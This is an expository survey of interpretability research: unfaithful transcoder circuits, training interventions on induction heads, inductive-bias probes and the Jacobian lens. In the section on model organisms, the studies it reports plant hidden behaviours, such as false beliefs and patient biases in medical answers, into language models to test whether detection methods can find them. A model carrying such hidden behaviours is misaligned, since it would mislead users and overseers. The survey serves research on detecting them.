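| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The substitute is correct on the repeated example and whenever at most one input is active, so it could score well on data dominated by these cases. Slightly lowering the second input in the repeated example reveals the error, because this lowers all three outputs.

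The *Jacobian* is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input, whereas the extra feature makes the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. This removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated.

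A memorising feature can be accurate, since the original network may have memorised the example too. In Olah's experiments, memorising features with no counterpart in the network appeared only when the data contained repeated examples and the training penalised active features. Olah calls the note preliminary and doubts that a perfect Jacobian match is the right goal for real models, because features that share neurons blur the Jacobian.

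### Two steps rewritten as one

A transcoder that writes to several layers can depart from the original model in another way. On a prompt asking for the country that matches Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained for single layers showed a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated features into the first layer, which removed the chain from the graph. If the original model contains the chain, the shorter graph misdescribes how the model works.

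*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests this possibility on a network with known steps. The network decides whether a differs from b and c differs from d, where every input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

- e = max(0, a − b − 1) and f = max(0, b − a − 1),
- g = max(0, c − d − 1) and h = max(0, d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer computes i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

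A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its eight active first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detected matching pairs. Transcoders trained for single layers also reproduced the outputs, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does.

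The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's output vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. Extending an active feature to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

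There is some evidence of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in most later ones, while single-layer transcoders spread them evenly. The two types also gave different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B continues a common software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph suggested that the model just looks up memorised text. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it shifted the predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". This supports the claim that the model uses something along the directions of the verb features, but nobody knows the full mechanism, so the cross-layer account could still be partly right.

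### Whether new inputs would reveal the difference

One objection to the Boolean example is that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and that such errors should appear on inputs outside the training set. The obvious test is to give the network and its substitute values other than 1 and −1. This test is useful, and it would catch the memorising feature in the absolute value model. However, it can miss a one-step substitute for the Boolean network. Consider

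i′ = the sum of max(0, ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) over the four choices of sign.

Each term detects one of the four true cases, as each of the transcoder's features does. For all inputs between −1 and 1, i′ equals i exactly, because i can be positive only when both differences exceed 1 in absolute value. The table compares them on ordinary inputs, on new inputs and after an intervention.

| Inputs (a, b, c, d) | Intervention | Original i | One-step i′ |
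|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9) | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | None | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Set e to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without an intervention, only inputs outside the original range expose this substitute, though a trained transcoder might fail sooner because its weights could generalize differently to new inputs. Setting e to 0 reveals the problem on an ordinary input, because the original uses e to compute i and the one-step version doesn't use e at all.

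Two procedures can give the same output for every possible input but reach it through different intermediate results, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Someone can reasonably treat them as equivalent when predicting outputs on new inputs, but not when predicting the effect of changing an intermediate result.

### Planted behaviours

Compiled programs and small trained circuits are far simpler than a chatbot, so researchers also fine-tune language models to have a particular hidden behaviour and test whether a method can discover it. They call these models *model organisms*. Fine-tuning determines what the model does but not which internal parts do it, so discovering the behaviour does not show that a method has found the mechanism.

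In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the training recipe. They trained 61 models, based on two language models with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. The seven recipes included training on example conversations, on documents describing the behaviour, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*direct preference optimisation*, or DPO). One recipe added the behaviour to the preference data from the base model's original training, to imitate how an unwanted behaviour might arise naturally.

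A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until different training methods produced each behaviour at similar rates. They also made 96 *distilled* models, each by training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the behaviour. The table gives the average accuracy of *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, at identifying the behaviour from unrelated prompts.

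| How the model acquired the behaviour | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1 |
| Preference data within the original training stage | 10.8 |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9 |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distillation from a DPO teacher | 5.6 |

So the same method can look fairly successful or almost useless on models that behave alike. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unnatural text leaves an easily detected trace, and that distilled models avoid it because they learn from a model's ordinary-looking answers. If so, a method may score well partly by detecting the style of the fine-tuning data.

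No simple correction works for every recipe. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although earlier work had found that such mixing reliably hid planted behaviours. The ranking of the recipes also varied with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability method. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the experimenters tested this only on the cake behaviour, which was hard to detect anyway. The best results generally required comparing a model with its version from before fine-tuning, which may not be possible for a behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

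### Side effects of the training recipe

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that matching the rate of the behaviour is not enough, because planting it can damage the rest of the model. They also measure general knowledge, ordinary conversation quality, and whether the model's written reasoning and activations still resemble the base model's.

In one existing collection, models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule often gave no reasons when asked to explain their answers. The training had damaged their ability to converse, which a researcher could mistake for a well-hidden rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which restored much of that ability. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more its rule tended to become visible through the *logit lens*, which passes intermediate activations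 through the network's final matrix.

They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This seems to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that more realistic training often hides a behaviour better. But Szablewski and colleagues measure realism by how the model acquired the behaviour, while the other paper measures it by how much of the base model survived. The 19 models also differ in behaviour and training recipe, and either difference could contribute to the correlation.

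In a further experiment, the direction of the relationship differed between biases. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical questions, and examined them with the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. The lens found more bias-related words in models with the racial bias that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer in models with the gender bias that kept more conversational ability (−0.40). A benchmark made with one recipe could therefore make a method look better or worse than it would on an undamaged model.

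To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO and advise against mixing in ordinary chat data unless there is a specific need for it, since it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones,

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_fine-tuned.

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 did not make the biased answers rarer. At 0.6 and below, they became too rare to meet the paper's standard for a successfully planted behaviour.

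## Changing training to test what a structure does

Ablating part of a trained network can show whether a behaviour depends on that part now. It cannot show whether the network needed the part to learn the behaviour, or whether the part only developed alongside it. Researchers test this with *training interventions*, in which they change how a network trains and compare the result with one trained normally.

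Much of this work concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "Lovelace". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, this takes two layers, because the position of "Lovelace" initially holds no information about the word before it. A previous token head in an earlier layer adds that information. The induction head can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token there.

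In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training when the loss drops sharply. At about the same time, models become better at *in-context learning*, the use of examples or patterns in the prompt. Ablations show that some trained models rely on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

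These models might have learned the sequences another way if induction heads had never formed. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also point out that a structure can be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Later parts of a network may adjust to cancel the output of a structure that no longer does anything useful, and removing the structure then causes damage. A structure that seems useless at the end of training may also have mattered earlier. Chen and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that needed neurons specialised for single classes, but only early in training.

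### A temporary dip in performance

Saved copies of a model from different points in training, known as *checkpoints*, can reveal some of this history. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined the indirect object task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models favoured the wrong name. At step 2,000, the smallest gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in only 31.7 per cent of sentences, where chance is 50. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period, so it was not getting worse at language in general. The dip was only in how the model ranked the two names relative to each other, and on almost every prompt its top prediction was some other token.

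The same intervention had opposite effects at the lowest point of the dip and at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with activations from a sentence that had a different name there. In the smallest model, this raised the logit difference by 0.953 at the low point but lowered it by 4.123 at the end. A study of only the finished model would have found that this state helps, but not that it had hurt earlier in training.

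To explain the dip, they looked for heads that favoured the repeated name. On separate test prompts, replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the smallest model. When they changed the name these heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which supports the claim that the heads copy names.

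The finished model also has a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John", but 1,000 steps later it gave 85 per cent. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early checkpoint and changed nothing else. This closed 35 per cent of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models. The same procedure closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model. The models seem to learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one, although the suppressing head accounts for only part of the recovery.

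The dip appeared in nine more versions of the smallest model trained with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, so it is not an accident of one run. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports a similar decline in a larger model, OLMo-2-7B. The direct contribution of heads that favour copied answers peaked after 9 billion tokens of training and had fallen by more than 85 per cent by 336 billion.

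These experiments do not show why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may make this order more likely. Dahiya and Blondin note that testing these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training to alter how copying develops.

### Penalising and rewarding a structure

Researchers have changed training in three main ways. They have penalised or rewarded the structure directly, fixed part of the computation to its ideal form so that the network has to learn only the rest, or changed the data so that the structure becomes more or less useful.

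Chen and colleagues used penalties and rewards to study BERT. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Earlier work found that pruning these heads did more damage than pruning others. But across 25 separately trained BERT models, the models whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar or at predicting missing words.

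This attention pattern appears abruptly during training. Soon afterwards, the model improves on BLiMP, a test of whether it can tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. To test whether the two developments are connected, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here L_words is the usual loss for predicting missing words, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically related words. The score γ measures the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language understanding tasks.

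| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The penalty lowered the BLiMP score and removed its sudden rise. These results support the claim that models learn grammar less well when they cannot use grammatical attention. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong, because the penalised models still scored well above chance (0.5). Rewarding grammatical attention did not improve grammar and made the models worse at everything else.

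The penalty also did more than remove the structure. Penalised models improved sooner at first, apparently because they learned to use more distant words. The experiment therefore compared two ways of learning, rather than one way with and without a single part. Briefly penalising grammatical attention gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, though this advantage faded with longer training.

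Grammatically related words also tend to be close together and related in meaning, so the penalty may have blocked attention that the model needed for other reasons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have altered some closely associated structure. However, they varied how long the penalty lasted, which shifted when grammatical attention appeared. The improvement in grammar always followed that attention, so a coincidence in timing is unlikely. Penalising a model for attending to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to show whether grammar is what matters.

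### Fixing part of the computation

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model had to find the answer in the input rather than memorise it.

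The model guessed between the two labels for a long time before its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. In the finished network, the strongest second-layer head could achieve 98 per cent accuracy without the other seven, and so could the other seven without it. Singh and colleagues trained the network again with only one second-layer head switched on throughout, to test whether it needed several heads to learn. Each of the eight heads learned the task by itself, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it, which ablating the finished network could not have shown.

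To explain the abrupt improvement, they used *clamping*, which holds part of the computation at its ideal values throughout training. The reasoning behind it is easiest to see with three numbers, a, b and c, that have to multiply to 1. If the error is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate of

(1 − abc)·bc.

When all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because a has little effect on the error while b and c are small. Fixing b and c at 1 makes the starting rate 1 − a = 0.9, so a starts improving immediately and slows smoothly as it approaches 1. A long plateau followed by a sudden improvement may therefore mean that several parts each improve slowly until the others have improved.

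The table shows what happened when Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the induction circuit, using a network with one second-layer head.

| Clamped part | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
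| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything except copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden change comes from three interacting parts, which carry information forward from the previous token, match the repeated character, and copy its label. They then used these parts to explain why some datasets delay learning. Adding more characters slowed the learning of the matching step but not the copying step, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching.

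Instead of clamping, researchers can measure how well each part works at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run. By this measure, both the copying step and the rest of the circuit seemed to develop abruptly, because each part's progress depends on the others. Clamping showed that copying develops smoothly if the other parts already work.

Results also depend on what is clamped. Singh and colleagues first fixed the first layer's weights to those of a trained network, but the second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization. The directions in which the first layer writes information depend on its starting weights, and a second layer with a different initialization has to learn them. They therefore fixed activations instead, but clamping the previous-token step kept apart information that normally shares the residual stream, which made the remaining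 task somewhat easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of these heads normally help with copying.

### Biasing attention towards the right pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, guided attention without fixing it completely. In one task, the model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of a particular set of input bits, meaning that it is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones. The sets stay the same throughout training, and a matrix A records them, with a 1 wherever an output bit depends on an input bit. To bias the model towards attending to the right inputs, the experimenters changed its attention weights to

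softmax(attention scores + cA),

where c sets the strength of the bias. With eight relevant inputs for each output, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the biased model converged in under 1,000. The contrast was similar in a second task, in which the model had to predict how a row of 512 cells would change according to rules about neighbouring cells.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer. The model must therefore find all eight relevant inputs among 16, and there are 12,870 possible sets. The attention bias removes this search but leaves the model to work out the parity, so the model's success is strong evidence that finding the right inputs was the bottleneck. A comparison with no bias does not rule out that concentrating attention on any few inputs would help, but this is unlikely here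 because the wrong inputs cannot give the right parity.

The result applies less directly to language, because the relevant positions are fixed in both tasks, whereas the positions an induction head must attend to depend on the content of the text. For language models, Baherwani and colleagues instead took attention patterns from the first checkpoint at which a Pythia model could repeat a string and copied them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint therefore mainly lacked the right attention patterns, although this doesn't show that biasing attention during training would have had the same effect.

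They also measured how much ordinary training varies, using ten versions of each Pythia model trained with different random seeds. At the smallest sizes, some versions never learned to repeat the string. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten did, but at very different training steps. A difference of this kind between one ordinary model and one altered model could therefore be due to chance. Repeating the comparison with several seeds makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out side effects of the intervention, which would recur with every seed.

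Even four seeds may be too few. When Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, the ability to repeat a word from the prompt tended to appear earlier, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently do so. They caution that firm conclusions would require more runs because the timing varies so much.

### Adding practice in copying

If induction heads are important for in-context learning, training on data that encourages them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some models trained only on natural text. Others also received snippets in which 20 random tokens were repeated in the same order (forward copying), in reverse order (backward copying), or in either order, chosen at random (mixed). The snippets were frequent at first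 and gradually disappeared by the end of training.

At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At the largest size, induction heads appeared earlier and were stronger when the model was trained on natural text alone. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly differed between the four kinds of training data. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

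Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the simple tasks, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| Forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
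| Backward copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Mixed | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in every case, and it did the most damage to models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that data can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. They suggest that training on the snippets created backup heads. This could explain the smaller drop after ablation, but the drop would also be smaller if the model used induction less. The figures for the smallest models may be unreliable, since removing random heads from one of them raised its score by 17 per cent.

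Models of the same size were all trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length. This *compute matching* rules out extra computation as the reason one group did better. However, because the budget was fixed, every snippet replaced some natural text. At every size, models that received snippets were worse at predicting ordinary text, and Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the lost text may explain part of their results.

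The backward snippets help separate these explanations, because they displace as much text as the forward ones but do not give practice in induction. In the largest models, the two kinds of snippet led to equally poor predictions of ordinary text, so practice in induction probably did not cause the harm. In the two larger sizes, backward copying also reduced the effect of ablating induction heads at least as much as forward copying did, and in the smallest size it did so nearly as much. The experiment therefore gives little reason to attribute the lower dependence on induction heads to practice in induction specifically.

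### Removing the incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did the reverse and made copying less useful. Their method, Hapax, excludes a token from the training loss if it has already followed the same previous token earlier in the text. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the second "Lovelace" would be excluded. The model still receives the whole text, but training no longer rewards it for predicting tokens that an induction head could copy. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss.

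In models with 1 billion parameters, Hapax reduced accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66 per cent relative to ordinary training, and fewer and weaker induction heads formed. Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and produce a new answer, such as naming the capital of a country. Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent with Hapax and 20.6 per cent with ordinary training. Some prompts contained the right answer among the examples, so the model could copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded these cases, accuracy was 22.1 per cent with Hapax and 15.1 per cent with ordinary training.

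Ignoring almost a third of the tokens could impair a model regardless of which tokens they are, so the experimenters trained another model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for ordinary training and 13.3 for Hapax. A *random-structure control* like this makes an equally large change without targeting the structure, so it rules out the size of the change as the explanation. It cannot rule out other effects of the targeted change, such as the loss of practice on common phrases. This control also covered only about the first quarter of training, so having fewer tokens to learn from could still have mattered later.

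The results are good evidence that models can learn these tasks without the usual sudden formation of induction heads. They do not show that models can do without induction entirely, because Hapax left some ability to copy. A stricter version of Hapax also ignored repetitions of similar tokens and reduced copying by 89 per cent. With copyable answers excluded, the model trained this way still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly. The main comparison used one seed for each kind of training, with two more in supplementary runs.

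Another way to reduce the need for induction heads is to give the network a different means of copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added an output component that can copy an earlier token directly. Their models relied on fewer induction heads, as expected if these heads normally form because copying reduces the loss. But the new component also gave the rest of the network a stronger training signal, and predictions improved even for tokens that the models did not copy. The decline in induction heads could therefore partly result from this broader change in learning.

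## Training a finished model further to test a prediction

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers also test accounts by training a finished model a little further. A few new examples do not determine how the model should behave on other inputs, so its behaviour on them depends largely on what it has already learned. An account of the model's internals should therefore predict how the new behaviour will spread. The test is informative if a rival account predicts a different pattern.

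Suppose a model has learned to continue the moves of a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it in place (S). On one account, the model tracks the walker's position. On a rival account, it tracks only which moves are legal next. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5, but every move is legal at positions 2, 3 and 4.

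An experimenter now trains the model to answer "1" after R R, which ends at position 3. Both accounts predict that the model will also answer "1" after R S R, which also ends at position 3. Only the rival predicts "1" after a single R, which ends at position 2. The model might learn to answer "1" to everything, so the experimenter has to repeat the training with many different sets of labels.

### The inductive bias probe

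Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general test. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others when the data are limited. A *world model*, in their sense, is a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. For the walker, φ(x) is the position after the moves in x. The simplest version of the test works as follows:

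1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after training on dataset D. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

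R-IB is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs in different states differently. A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Two states receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect model would score only about 0.5 on D-IB by this formula. The published scores therefore use a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

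Vafa and colleagues applied the test to the walker and to Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The Othello models received only lists of moves, and the state is the position of all the discs. The table compares trained models with models of the same design that started the test from random weights. LSTM and Mamba-2 are alternatives to the transformer.

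| Model | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, random weights | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

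The trained models' top predictions were legal every time for the walker and about 90 per cent of the time in Othello. For the walker, the original training raised R-IB in all five designs that Vafa and colleagues tested, though never close to 1. In Othello, the original training lowered D-IB in all five. The trained Othello transformer was no better than one with random weights at treating two games alike when they led to the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

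The rival account from the walker example helps explain this. Vafa and colleagues found that, for pairs of inputs in different states, every model's predictions were significantly more alike when the same moves were legal in both. They also fine-tuned models to output the Othello board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still implied the right set of legal moves. This is good evidence that legal moves influence how these models generalise, but they may not be the only influence. States with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways, as positions 2, 3 and 4 are for the walker.

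### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the next position, so they make up the state.

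They then fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. Because these outputs are not just 0 or 1, they measured how similar two predictions were by

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where E_D is the average over datasets. For comparison, they calculated the same quantity for an *oracle*, a model that receives the true state as its input. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

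In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), none of which resembled Newton's law. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

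Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas do show that its predictions follow no simple law. But this kind of search always returns a formula, and when no simple one fits, small differences between samples can change which one it returns.

The oracle may also set too high a standard. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², so its own mass cancels out, and the simulation ignored the pull between planets. A planet's mass therefore barely affects the positions the transformer learned from, whereas the oracle received the mass directly. This cannot explain the whole failure, because a model that used Newtonian mechanics could still have learned how the force varies with distance, and three of the five formulas do not include distance at all. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues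 recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### What a failed probe means

A model may fail the test because it does not represent the state, or because fine-tuning on a small dataset does not use the representation it has. Comparison with the oracle does not separate these explanations, because the oracle does not need to extract the state from its own activations. A better control would be a network built to compute the state internally, like those Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a known circuit. If such a network also failed, the test would not detect a world model even when one was present.

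Some failures of this kind are to be expected. A model might track the Othello board perfectly but also represent the order of the moves. If the fine-tuned model relies on that order, it will make different predictions for two games that reach the same board, which lowers R-IB. A model that represents the board square by square may extend a label from one board to similar boards, which lowers D-IB.

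Probes give a different picture of Othello models. Using linear probes, Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the results depended on whether the probe described discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Vafa and colleagues consider it an advantage that their own test depends only on whether two inputs share a state, not on how anyone describes that state. They add that a probe cannot show which of several decodable states a model uses.

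The two kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Vafa and colleagues study how a model learns because people use these models as starting points for new tasks. Their results are direct evidence against the claim that this transformer would apply Newtonian mechanics to a new physics problem after a little training. In Othello, models that scored better on the test also more easily learned new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more discs. The results are much weaker evidence that nothing inside the transformer corresponds to a force or a velocity, or that nothing inside the Othello models corresponds to the board.

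### The Jacobian lens

Further training can also test a positive claim about internals. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make such a claim about Anthropic's Claude models, drawing on *global workspace* theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A person can report that information and reason with it, but can't do either with the rest. Gurnee and colleagues argue that representations of words a language model could say play a similar role. Their claim is about function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

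They find these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. Let h_{ℓ,t} be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative ∂h_{final,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t} is a matrix that records how a small change there would alter the final residual stream at position t′. The lens averages this matrix over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 pieces of text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}].

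It then treats J_ℓ as a replacement for all the remaining layers and applies the network's final matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The result is a ranking of tokens. A token ranks highly if activations like this one tend to make the model output it, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate this general tendency from how the model uses an activation in one context. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

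Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a *lens vector*, the direction for one token. Gurnee and colleagues define *J-space* as the part of an activation that can be reproduced by adding a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

### Swapping unspoken words

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this representation by exchanging it for "ant". If the columns of V are the two lens vectors, the coordinates of an activation h along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The altered activation is

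h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c),

where c_swapped has the two coordinates in reverse order. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken word for a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer. If the lens vector for "ant" worked only because it overlaps with the one for "6", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

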